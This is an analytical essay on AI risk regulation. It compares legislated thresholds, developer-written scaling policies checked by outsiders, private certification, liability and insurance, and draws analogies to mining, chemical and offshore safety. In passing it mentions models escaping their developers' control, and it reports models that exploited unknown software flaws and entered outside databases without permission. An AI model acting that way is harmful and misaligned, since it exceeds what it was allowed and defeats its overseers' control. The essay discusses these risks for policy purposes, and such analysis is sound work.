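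The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined by nearly the same casualty and damage figures that California uses. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order by making a new finding. A developer that disobeyed an order could pay up to $10 million per violation per day.

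Anthropic has written its own bill, which became public in October 2026. To be blocked, a model would have to pose an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the developer could pay, would have 72 hours to report such a danger to the Commerce Department. The department would then have to present its evidence to a federal judge, who would decide whether to stop the release.

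Both proposals would have Congress write the size of the harm into law, but neither seems to state how likely that harm must be. The Secretary would decide what counts as imminent under the FRONTIER Act, and a judge would decide under Anthropic's draft. Suppose tests suggested a 1-in-1,000 chance that a model would help someone kill a million people within a year. The expected toll would be 1,000 deaths, but it is unclear whether the Secretary or a judge would call that risk imminent.

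Anthropic says the draft would put its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, into law. The framework would also have let governments block models because of risks from automated AI research, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Urges Governments to Secure Power to Halt Dangerous AI*. Press accounts of the October draft do not list that risk, although it is the one for which Anterola and colleagues found a usable floor.

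### A limit shared between developers

AI companies could also agree on a common limit without waiting for a legislature. For example, they might cap model capabilities and let a company exceed the cap only after it shows that its safeguards are adequate.

A common limit would need a measure that every company could report. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. But reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

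A shared limit would answer the argument from competition if every leading company joined and the measure worked, but the argument from legitimacy would remain because the companies would still decide how much risk everyone else must accept.

### Uncertain estimates, outdated numbers and industry influence

Koessler and colleagues favour public risk thresholds in principle but do not think regulators should enforce them mechanically yet, because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. If the legal limit is 1 in 10,000 and experts' estimates range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, a company can find an expert whose estimate for its model is below the limit. A legal limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds. American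 nuclear regulators similarly use a risk threshold to work out which safety measures to require.

The poor quality of risk estimates is a serious objection to a rule that bans any model whose estimated risk exceeds a fixed number. It is a weaker objection to having a public authority set the threshold, since a developer that sets its own has to rely on the same estimates. A regulator could choose the acceptable risk, translate it into a test as well as current knowledge allows, and enforce the test.

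But the test may go out of date quickly. No model had completed the 32-step network attack before 2026, and two had by April of that year. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute and leaving licensed verifiers to judge each company's framework.

But the bill does contain one technical number that could go out of date. Like California's law, the bill applies only above 10^26 computing operations, and the Under Secretary could raise that figure but not lower it. If better methods let developers train equally dangerous models with less computing, those models could fall outside the bill, including its emergency powers. Letting the Under Secretary lower the figure would fix this problem.

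The companies may also end up drafting the rules. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in June for governments to have the power to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance. TechSpot worried instead that the October draft was too lax, since it apparently would not treat 49 deaths and $999 million in damage as a problem. The draft's thresholds closely follow California's law, so Anthropic did not invent them.

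Companies may have more influence over the definitions and tests that give such figures their effect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that most of what OpenAI's proposal for regulation depends on does not exist yet, including threshold definitions and institutions to assess models. Policymakers would have to do much of the work of creating it. If they lack the staff, they will probably have to borrow definitions from the companies, as Anterola and colleagues did for AI research.

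## The case for thresholds written by developers and checked by outsiders

A regulator that has to borrow its definitions from companies could do so openly, by making each company write its own rules while keeping the power to reject them. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite (1982) proposed this for business in general in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, drawing on research in coal mines and drug companies. He thought that governments could not afford to inspect firms properly and that trusting firms to regulate themselves was naive.

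### How enforced self-regulation works

Under *enforced self-regulation*, the government compels each firm to write rules suited to its own operations. A public agency hears from citizens' groups, then approves the rules or sends them back if they are too lax. Breaking approved rules is an offence. The firm also sets up an internal compliance group to enforce the rules day to day, and government inspectors mainly check that this group is independent and tough. If managers overrule the group, its director commits a crime by failing to tell the agency.

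An AI developer would have to submit its scaling policy to the agency before relying on it. If the agency found the policy's phrase "meaningful help" too vague, the developer would have to rewrite it. If the developer's safety team later found that a release would break the policy and the chief executive went ahead anyway, the head of the team would have to report it.

Parts of the model already existed in 1982. American coal companies wrote their own plans for supporting mine roofs, and the Mine Safety and Health Administration approved them. In a 1981 case, a court sentenced a Vanhoose Coal Company official to 60 days in prison for not following an approved plan, after a roof fall killed one miner and injured another. Another court upheld penalties against Chrysler for building cars that departed from its approved specifications, which was enough for a violation even if, as Chrysler argued,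 the cars still met federal emission limits.

The agency could approve only rules that met minimum standards set by the legislature, which would limit firms' freedom to decide how safe to be. A chapter in *Regulatory Theory* credits Braithwaite with giving business a significant role while keeping the state central. One of Braithwaite's suggestions was to base the minimum on the best firms. Westmoreland Coal had 21 lost-workday injuries per 200,000 hours of work in its underground mines, United States Steel had 3, and five of the 20 largest producers had fewer than 6. Congress could tell the agency to approve only rules that it expected to bring a company's rate below 6. An AI regulator could not do this for catastrophes, because developers have no accident rates to compare.

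### What the firm's own rules could do better

A law that covers every firm tends to be either very long or very vague. Many countries, for example, require companies to publish "true and fair" accounts, and a company in trouble can usually find an expert to testify that its accounts met that standard. A rule for a single firm can be short and specific, which makes a breach easier to prove. AI developers already write their own rules, but they use vague words like "meaningful" and "severe", probably because nobody can make them revise the text.

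In *Responsive Regulation*, which revised the proposal, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) also argue that a strict uniform rule can do less good than rules that differ between firms. Suppose ten factories each emit 100 tons of a pollutant, and each expects to pay $3 million in penalties if it ignores the law. If the law requires a 50% cut and this costs each factory less than $3 million, all ten comply and emissions fall by 500 tons. If the law instead requires an 80% cut, which costs five new factories $2 million each and five old ones $5 million each, the old factories ignore the law and risk the penalty, and emissions fall by only 400 tons. An agency that approved cuts of 80% for the new factories and 50% for the old ones would reduce emissions by 650 tons.

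This argument is weaker for AI, because developers would all press for the laxest threshold that the agency had approved for a rival.

The firm's own inspectors may also find more than the government's. At one Australian drug plant, three inspectors from the company's headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit. Company inspectors can also plant faults to test the staff. One quality manager slipped understrength samples into the laboratory's work to see whether staff would report them. An AI developer could test its evaluators in the same way, by giving them a model it knew was dangerous.

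### The weaknesses its authors concede

Company lawyers would study the rules more closely than any official and sneak in provisions the agency did not fully understand. Braithwaite admits there is "no satisfactory answer" to this, except that companies find loopholes in every kind of law. The compliance group could never be fully independent. Even if managers could not fire its director, they could cut its budget or refuse its travel requests.

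Approving so many sets of rules would also take time. Mine safety officials needed only a couple of working days to review most plans, but up to 30 for an innovative one. Nearly all AI frameworks would be innovative, but there are few developers. If each of a dozen frameworks took 300 working days to review, the work would occupy about 16 full-time staff. Recruiting people who could do it well might be harder than funding their salaries.

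Ayres and Braithwaite do not claim the model is best in most circumstances. They think government inspectors do better when firms are small, or when inspectors can carry good ideas from one firm to another. They also suggest putting the burden of proof on the firm by having the state set a strict default rule, which a firm can escape only by getting its own rule approved. For example, the default could bar public release of any AI model that completed the 32-step network attack, unless the developer had persuaded the agency to accept a different threshold.

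Braithwaite's most important concession for AI is that firms should not write every rule themselves. Braithwaite was content for mines to write their own roof plans, partly because the miners who worked under the roof could object. Some did, and made the agency withdraw its approval. But Braithwaite wanted a national, non-negotiable limit on coal dust, because the danger of cosy local deals was too great. The acceptable risk of an AI catastrophe looks much more like the dust limit. The people at risk are spread across the world, and few of them will ever read a scaling policy. By Braithwaite's reasoning, a developer could write the tests and safeguards, but a public body should set the acceptable level of risk.

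### How strong the present checks are

No American law yet gives a public body the power to approve an AI developer's threshold. The checks that exist or are due to start are weaker.

| Check | Who can reject a lax threshold | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Publication only | Nobody, though critics can complain | Scaling policies before the state laws |
| Penalty for breaking one's own framework | Nobody | California; New York from January 2027 |
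| Independent audit | The auditor, if its terms allow | Illinois from 2028; the White House Accord, which is voluntary |
| Approval before use | A public body | Mine roof plans; banks' internal models |

Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

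In September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. The White House announced the deadlines in December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have a common standard to apply. The combination of an internal team and an outside check resembles Braithwaite's, but breaking a voluntary commitment is not in itself an offence.

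How much an audit adds depends on what the auditor judges. Suppose a developer promises to add safeguards once a model can design a new pathogen without human help. An auditor who only checks whether the developer follows its framework will pass it if it keeps that promise, even if the threshold is far too high. An auditor who also judges whether the threshold is adequate could object.

Under American rules on oil spills, companies wrote their own prevention plans, and an outside professional engineer had to certify that each plan followed good engineering practice. The Environmental Protection Agency reviewed a plan only after a spill, but could seek penalties of $5,000 a day if the company departed from it. The engineer could rely on an established profession's view of good practice, which AI auditors mostly still lack.

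### Trust but verify

The California report and the Carnegie report on carrying out SB 53 defend checking developers' practices without requiring approval for them. Their argument starts from what the Carnegie report calls an "evidence dilemma". If legislators act too early, they may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait, the public may suffer preventable harm. The "trust but verify" approach is meant to avoid both mistakes. The developer, which has most of the expertise, designs its own practices and publishes the evidence for them. Government tests the developer's claims, collects reports of what goes wrong, and uses what it learns to write better rules later.

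Outside checks on a developer's thresholds cannot rely only on evidence from the developer. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend protecting whistleblowers, giving outside evaluators legal protection, and setting up a system for reporting harmful incidents. They also want governments to be able to revise the thresholds that determine which companies a law covers, including what those thresholds measure.

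Government can test by experiment a developer's claim that its model cannot help a novice make a known pathogen, but no experiment can show whether that capability is the right threshold for adding safeguards. Under "trust but verify," the developer keeps making that decision until a legislature takes it over.

The approach also relies on evidence of danger appearing before the worst harm does. For cyberattacks, that evidence came quickly. Singer and colleagues report that in the year after SB 53 passed, models exploited previously unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. An engineered pandemic might come without such warning. The Carnegie report acknowledges that further policy should follow SB 53, and says that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

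### Dean Ball's private certifiers

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that private bodies do most of the checking. A government commission would license several of them, and each would publish its own safety and security standards. Developers could choose a body and apply for certification, with annual audits. In return, they would get a *safe harbour*, meaning conditional protection from liability. As long as they were certified, they would not have to pay damages when other people misused their models.

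The protection would not cover harm done by a model that escaped from its developer's own systems. A developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent would also lose the protection, as would one whose certifier withdrew it for failing to meet the standards. A developer that was merely careless would keep it as long as it was still certified.

Ball argues that a centralised regulator would be slow, short of money and open to lobbying, including from professions that AI threatens. Several private bodies could instead try different methods and compete to keep costs down. Ball also thinks courts are poorly suited to dealing with misuse. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and Ball regards AI as a similarly basic technology with too many uses for its maker to answer for all of them. Juries with no expertise would set the first standards, in whatever order cases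 reached them.

The comparison with telephones is not very convincing. Ball's list of safeguards includes monitoring how people use a model and making it resist attempts to get around its restrictions, and Ball says only the developer can take primary responsibility for such tasks. Phone companies do not usually have that kind of control over what callers say.

The main objection to Ball's bargain is that it removes the pressure to keep private standards rigorous. Take the developer whose model has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, and suppose the disaster would come from misuse. If fully liable, the developer would spend up to $100 million a year to remove the risk. With a complete safe harbour, it would have little financial reason to spend more than its certifier required. The certifier would then need to know which safeguards were worth their cost, although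 the case for liability was that no outsider would need to know this.

Even a better-designed safe harbour could not easily attract many developers without weakening deterrence. Developers will join only if the protection is worth more to them than the cost of certification. The more often courts would otherwise hold them liable for misuse, the more of them will join, but the stronger the deterrent the public gives up.

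Ball recognises that developers might choose the most lenient certifier. If a certifier neglected its work, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose the safe harbour. A careful developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a lax certifier, even a cheap one. But if most leading developers had chosen the same certifier, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, so the commission might hesitate.

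One of Ball's suggested variations would answer more of the objection by limiting the safe harbour to incidents with less than, say, $500 million in property damage, or with deaths below some limit. Developers would then still face lawsuits over the disasters that scaling policies are meant to prevent, though they could pay damages only up to their means. Outside checks do not require a safe harbour, however. Braithwaite kept civil liability alongside public approval, to deal with experiments that went wrong. Ball needs to offer developers an incentive because certification is voluntary, whereas Illinois requires the audit.

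### Where the three positions part

Some of the disagreement between these positions is about who has the right to impose a risk, which evidence cannot settle. The rest is about four factual questions.

The case depends partly on whether liability influences the threshold a developer chooses. If developers do not expect to pay for most of the harm they might cause, the main argument for letting them choose the threshold fails. Ball's bargain would fail too, since developers who do not fear lawsuits have no reason to seek protection from them.

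It is also unclear whether self-written criteria improve safety. Braithwaite and the defenders of liability both expect firms to make good use of what they know. If plants that write their own plans turn out no safer than plants under uniform rules, the case for a public threshold is stronger.

A developer should change its threshold when it learns something new, but it may also be tempted to relax one that its next model is about to cross. A public body that had to approve thresholds could block such a change, whereas outsiders could only object if the developer just had to publish its thresholds.

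Finally, the positions depend to different degrees on whether outsiders can check a developer's work. If outsiders can't, audits and approvals are worth little, and so is a public threshold, because someone has to measure the model against it. Strict liability needs the least checking in advance, but after a disaster a court would still have to work out whether the model caused it.

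## Whether liability reaches the developer's decision

The case for letting developers choose their own thresholds assumes that they will pay for the harm they cause. Take again the developer whose model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. If it is fully liable, it expects to pay $100 million a year, so it buys the $50 million safeguard that removes the risk. But suppose the company has only $20 billion. It cannot pay more than that, whatever a court orders, so it expects to pay only $20 million a year, and the safeguard is no longer worth buying.

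### When the damages exceed what the firm can pay

Lawyers call a firm *judgment-proof* if it cannot pay the full damages that a court could order. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this changes a firm's choices. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible judgment of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. If *y* is the firm's assets, the firm in the basic model of care now minimises

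*x* + *p(x)* × (the smaller of *y* and *L*)

The fewer assets a firm has, the less care it takes, and below some point it takes none.

The developer's risk threshold therefore depends on its wealth. If it could pay for all the damage, the safeguard would be worth buying at any yearly chance of disaster above 1 in 2,000. With only $20 billion, the safeguard would be worth buying only above 1 in 400. The developer would also release models it ought to withhold. If a model earns $80 million a year and no safeguard exists, a developer that expects to pay $100 million a year in damages would lose money by releasing it, but one that expects to pay $20 million would make $60 million.

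Limited assets also remove the financial reason to make a disaster smaller. Suppose a monitoring system would catch an attack halfway through and cut the damage from $100 billion to $40 billion. Either amount would bankrupt the developer, so it would gain nothing financially from the system.

Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability, which counts against strict liability for AI. Suppose a $15 million safeguard would halve the chance of disaster. Under strict liability, it would save the $20 billion developer only $10 million a year in expected damages, so the developer wouldn't buy it. Under negligence, if courts consider the safeguard part of reasonable care, buying it would free the developer from liability and save $20 million. The $50 million safeguard would be too expensive under either rule.

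The victims also have to win in court. If they have a one-in-four chance of persuading a court that the developer is responsible, its expected liability falls again, from $20 million a year to $5 million. The $50 million safeguard is then worth buying only if the yearly chance of disaster is above 1 in 100. Even victims who win may not get full damages. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they think "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability is unfair.

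### Whether a high market value changes the result

The leading developers are worth far more than $20 billion. In May 2026, Anthropic had reportedly agreed to raise money at a $900 billion valuation, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. Anthropic went public that November at a higher valuation.

But a company's market value depends on the profits investors expect, and a disaster could wipe out many of those profits if customers left or governments banned the model. If a $900 billion company lost 90% of its value, the remaining $90 billion would not cover the damage in the example, and lenders with a claim on particular assets would usually collect before the victims.

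The shareholders could still lose the whole $900 billion through the fall in value and the damages. A 1-in-1,000 chance of that each year is an expected loss of $900 million a year, eighteen times the price of the safeguard. A very valuable developer therefore has a strong financial reason to prevent a $100 billion disaster, although most of that reason comes from how investors and customers would react.

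I would not rest the case for self-written thresholds on this, though.

 

A company's share price falls only if people learn that its model was involved. The deterrent also stops growing once a disaster is large enough to wipe out the company's value. At the same odds, a $10 trillion disaster would cost society an average of $10 billion a year, but shareholders would still expect to lose only $900 million, so a $2 billion safeguard would not pay for itself from their perspective. A company valued for rapid growth may also lose more from a delayed release than a smaller one would. A rival that is running out of money has little value to protect, like the failing banks that no penalty could deter.

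### How often harm leads to a payment

To win a negligence case, a victim must show that the developer's carelessness caused the injury. This can be hard even when the harm is clear. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that if a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never find out that AI was involved, let alone which model. Other companies may also have modified the model or built the product that the criminal used.

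Food poisoning shows how far this problem can weaken liability. *Food Safety and Product Liability* (Buzby and Frenzen, 1999) estimated that fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases led to a lawsuit. The figure is rough. *Product Liability and Microbial Foodborne Illness* (Buzby, Frenzen and Rasco, 2001) says that nobody knows how many consumers seek compensation, because information on complaints and private settlements is hard to get.

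Jury trial results are public. Plaintiffs won 55 of 175 foodborne illness trials between 1988 and 1997, with a median award of $25,560, according to the US Department of Agriculture magazine *Amber Waves* (2004). The average award across all trials, counting losses as zero, was $41,888, or $183,053 in trials where someone had died. Two awards made up about half of the total. *Penalties for Foodborne Illness*, which covers 511 trials from 1979 to 2014, found similar results, with plaintiffs winning 34.8% of cases and a median award of $32,264.

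If 1 illness in 10,000 led to a trial with the average result, food companies would expect to pay about $4 per illness. Settlements would raise this, but even a twentyfold increase would bring it to only about $84. Most food poisoning is mild, so a low average does not by itself show that the law failed. Tracing made a large difference at trial, however, as plaintiffs who named a specific germ or illness could expect $82,333, compared with $4,554 for those who did not.

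Large outbreaks are different, because health officials investigate them and often find the source. A restaurant chain whose hamburgers caused an outbreak in 1993 lost an estimated $160 million in 18 months and rebuilt its safety programme. AI-assisted phishing resembles ordinary food poisoning, because many victims cannot trace their losses. A catastrophe would be more like a large outbreak, because governments would investigate it intensively, but they might identify the attacker without learning which model had helped.

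Chemical accidents are usually easy to trace, and the more common problem is that the company responsible cannot pay for the damage. West Fertilizer, a small company in Texas, had $1 million in liability insurance when its ammonium nitrate exploded in 2013, killing 15 people and wrecking part of the town. The damage came to well over $100 million. Even when a company can pay, liability may not prevent an accident. BP set aside more than $1.6 billion for claims after an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, and it could afford to pay them, but the prospect of paying had not prevented the explosion.

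### What a self-written policy does in a lawsuit

A scaling policy can help either side in court, and a developer's lawyers will have this in mind when they draft it.

Victims can cite other developers' policies against a developer that falls short of them, but matching its rivals does not necessarily protect a developer from liability. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio. Tugboats commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost. By the same reasoning, a court could find a developer negligent for omitting a $50 million safeguard that would prevent $100 million a year in expected harm, even if none of its rivals had one.

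A policy can also show what the developer foresaw. Courts generally excuse a company when a third party misuses its product in an unforeseeable way. A developer whose policy sets a threshold for biological weapons can hardly argue that a biological attack was unforeseeable. This gives the developer a reason to describe dangers in general terms and omit any the law does not require it to discuss.

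The state laws could strengthen that incentive. Victims cannot sue under California's SB 53 when a developer violates its own framework, but courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as powerful evidence of negligence, so victims might cite the breach in an ordinary lawsuit. A judge would have to decide whether a rule the developer wrote for itself deserves the same weight. If it does, specific promises add much more to the developer's legal risk than vague ones.

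Customers and investors might instead claim that the company deceived them by breaking the promises in its policy. Regulators can make a similar claim. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Most victims of an engineered pandemic would never have relied on a scaling policy, so a claim of deception would do little for them. But the risk of such a claim gives the policy's drafter a reason to write "we aim to" instead of "we will".

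The developer can defend itself by showing that it followed its policy. Under ordinary law this helps but is not conclusive, since even compliance with a regulation does not usually rule out negligence. A drafter who expects to use the policy this way will want a long list of tests and reviews that are each easy to complete, because a long list looks careful to a jury. Combined with the fear of broken promises, this probably favours policies that are detailed about procedure and vague about when to stop.

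### AI cases so far

Courts have decided very little about the liability of companies that make general-purpose models. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case will not establish how much care such a company owes its users.

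The family of a school shooting victim has sued OpenAI, Transformer reported in May 2026. The family alleges that ChatGPT told the attacker how to use firearms and when to strike to cause the most casualties. The case could help settle whether a developer is liable for a user's crime. It would reveal less about how courts would handle a catastrophe, since OpenAI could presumably pay any damages in this case.

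Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in November 2026 to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity. An order to stop would have a court set the risk threshold rather than make developers pay for harm.

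Kierans and colleagues note that the European Union abandoned its proposed AI liability directive in early 2025. The EU's revised product liability directive, due to apply from December 9, 2026, counts software as a product, but claimants will still have to connect their injury to a defect.

### The Illinois bill that would have made the policy a complete defence

In February 2026, Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. In return, it would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its tests.

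Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that did something criminal without meaningful human involvement. The protocol had to summarise the developer's thresholds and give an "illustrative summary" of what the developer "may" do when a model reached them. The developer could redact the published text to protect trade secrets, and nobody had to approve or audit it.

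The bill protected developers only from the largest claims. A careless developer whose model did $900 million in damage could owe the full amount, but at $1 billion it would owe nothing. This is the reverse of Ball's suggestion to limit a safe harbour to smaller incidents. The bill also required the developer to follow its protocol "prior to the release", so a developer that later neglected the monitoring it had promised would apparently keep its protection unless it had been reckless.

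In the $100 billion example, expected liability for a developer that was careless but not reckless would fall from $20 million a year to zero. The bill also let the developer decide how demanding its protocol would be.

OpenAI testified in favour of the bill, which its sponsor had called "an initiative of OpenAI". A spokesperson said that approaches like it reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible", and Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said it would be very hard to prove that a developer had acted intentionally. Even Cunningham thought it "highly unlikely" that the final version would include sweeping liability relief, according to PPC Land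 (2026).

In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the safe harbour in SB 3444. Its representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, said the company had backed the bill as a step towards consistent national standards and had been "silent" on the liability provision. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed SB 315, which requires annual audits. SB 3444 never left committee, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July.

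The episode is weak evidence that developers worry about liability. A company that never expected to pay damages would gain little from a liability shield, but OpenAI gave other reasons for supporting the shield and withdrew that support once it became controversial.

### Insurance, punitive damages and shared funds

If a developer could not pay for a disaster, the law could require it to buy insurance that would cover the losses. Few developers would buy enough by choice, because part of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. In Shavell's example, that part is 70% for a person with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of coverage.

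Suppose the law required the $20 billion developer to insure against the whole $100 billion disaster. A fair premium would be $100 million a year without the $50 million safeguard and nothing with it, so the developer would buy the safeguard. But this works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard is in place and effective. If it can't, it has to charge the same premium either way, and the developer no longer risks even its own $20 billion. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) argues that in that case compulsory insurance may be worse than requiring companies to own a minimum amount of assets.

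A minimum-asset rule set at the full harm would require a developer to have $100 billion to run a risk that does $100 million in harm in an average year. Many developers that could easily pay the average, and whose models are worth more than that to society, would have to leave the industry. Shavell therefore finds that the best minimum is lower than the full harm, so part of the original problem remains.

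Insuring AI catastrophes would be difficult. Insurers have no history of such disasters from which to calculate a premium, and a large one could bankrupt an insurer. Some insurers are trying to avoid AI risks altogether. Since January 2026, standard American policy forms have included optional wording that excludes harm from generative AI. PPC Land reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI still thinks compulsory cover would be a decent step, because it would push insurers to assess the risks realistically.

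Weil's punitive damages for near misses would make a developer pay before the catastrophe, while it still had money. But this works only if the developer can pay the award. In the earlier example, $10 billion was enough because the smaller accident had a 1-in-10 chance of happening. At a 1-in-1,000 chance, the award would have to be $1 trillion, which the $20 billion developer could not pay.

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear companies fund a shared pool that pays for accidents once a plant's own insurance runs out. Insurance pools paid roughly $71 million in claims and legal costs after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The act also caps the industry's liability at the amount of insurance available. Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap does not limit the damage an accident could do.

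A similar pool for AI could compensate victims without making developers more careful. Suppose five developers with $20 billion each agreed to share the cost of any disaster equally. Together they could pay the full $100 billion, but the developer with the dangerous model would still expect to pay only $20 million a year, so it would not buy the $50 million safeguard. The other four would expect to pay $80 million a year between them for a risk they did not create. They would have good reason to make the safeguard a condition of membership, if they could inspect a competitor's models and agree on what to require.

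Public regulators already impose such requirements on the nuclear industry, and Weil argues that scientists understand fairly well which rules prevent nuclear disasters. They do not yet understand this as well for AI. If government covered the most extreme AI risks without also regulating them, Weil told Politico, it would be "like giving up on policy for mitigating those risks".

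## Chemical plants that set their own tolerable risk

American chemical plants have operated since the 1990s under rules much like those AI developers now face. The companies that run them are liable for accidents and must write their own safety plans, but no public body tells them how much risk is acceptable.

*Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) notes that American plants had more than a dozen accidents in the 1980s that could have been as bad as the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Members of Congress saw poor management inside the plants as a critical cause. After these accidents, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers, issued its process safety management standard in 1992. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) followed in 1996 with a risk management programme meant to protect the plants'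 neighbours as well.

### What the two rules require

Under OSHA's standard, a team at the plant must work out what could go wrong in each hazardous process, which safeguards would prevent it, and what would happen if those safeguards failed. The team must repeat this hazard analysis at least every five years, and the company must resolve the team's recommendations and record how. The EPA's programme also requires the plant to list its hazardous chemicals, describe possible catastrophic accidents, and write and carry out a plan to prevent them.

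Neither rule sets an acceptable level of risk. Suppose two refineries each find a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an explosion. One adds a safeguard, and the other decides the risk is low enough. Both can comply, as long as their equipment is consistent with accepted engineering practice.

Coglianese argues in *Reducing Risk with Management-Based Regulation* that this approach suits the industry because its plants vary so much. OSHA's standard covered more than 25,000 facilities and the EPA's programme more than 70,000, and accidents often came from how a particular plant's parts and people interacted. Coglianese also doubts that lawsuits would be enough, partly because firms may overlook such unlikely disasters.

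### How a company chooses the missing number

Many companies set their own limit and apply it through *layer-of-protection analysis*. Engineers start with a fault that could lead to an accident, estimate how often it occurs, and multiply by the chance that each barrier fails to stop it:

accidents per year = faults per year × chance that barrier 1 fails × chance that barrier 2 fails

Suppose a cooling pump fails once in 10 years. The operator's response to an alarm fails 1 time in 10, and an automatic shutdown fails 1 time in 100, so the chance of an explosion is 1 in 10,000 a year. That is acceptable to a company whose limit is 1 in 10,000, but a company whose limit is 1 in 100,000 has to add another barrier, such as a relief valve that fails no more than 1 time in 10.

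Neither limit depends on how much it costs to reduce the risk. If the explosion would do $1 billion in harm, the relief valve reduces the expected harm from $100,000 a year to $10,000, so it is worth up to $90,000 a year. A fully liable company would buy the valve for $20,000 a year, even though the laxer limit does not require it. The company would not buy it for $500,000 a year, but the stricter limit would still require it.

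The calculation also depends on the barriers failing independently. Suppose the shutdown and the alarm use the same pressure sensor, and the shutdown fails mainly because that sensor sticks. The alarm will then usually fail when the shutdown does, so it adds almost no protection. The true chance of an explosion is about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the calculated figure.

An optimistic estimate can have the same effect as a lax limit. If the engineers assume that the pump fails once in 100 years instead of once in 10, the calculated risk drops to 1 in 100,000 and the plant meets the stricter limit without buying anything. An outsider who reads only the company's limit would miss the optimistic assumption.

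Companies also often apply the limit to each chain of events separately. A plant with 200 separate ways to have a serious accident, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance a year, has about a 1-in-50 chance of a serious accident each year. How strict a limit of 1 in 10,000 is therefore depends on how many chains of events the company applies it to.

### Operators who must persuade a regulator

In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the British part of the North Sea, and killed 167 people. After a public inquiry, Britain required each offshore operator to submit a *safety case*, an argument that it has identified and controlled the major hazards. The operator cannot run the installation unless the regulator accepts the safety case.

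Norway has a similar system, in which companies write their own acceptance criteria for major accidents but must also reduce risk further where they reasonably can. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a US National Academies committee report, operators in both countries must show before they begin work that their plans rest on rigorous analysis. The regulators' technical experts examine the plans closely and often help the operator improve them.

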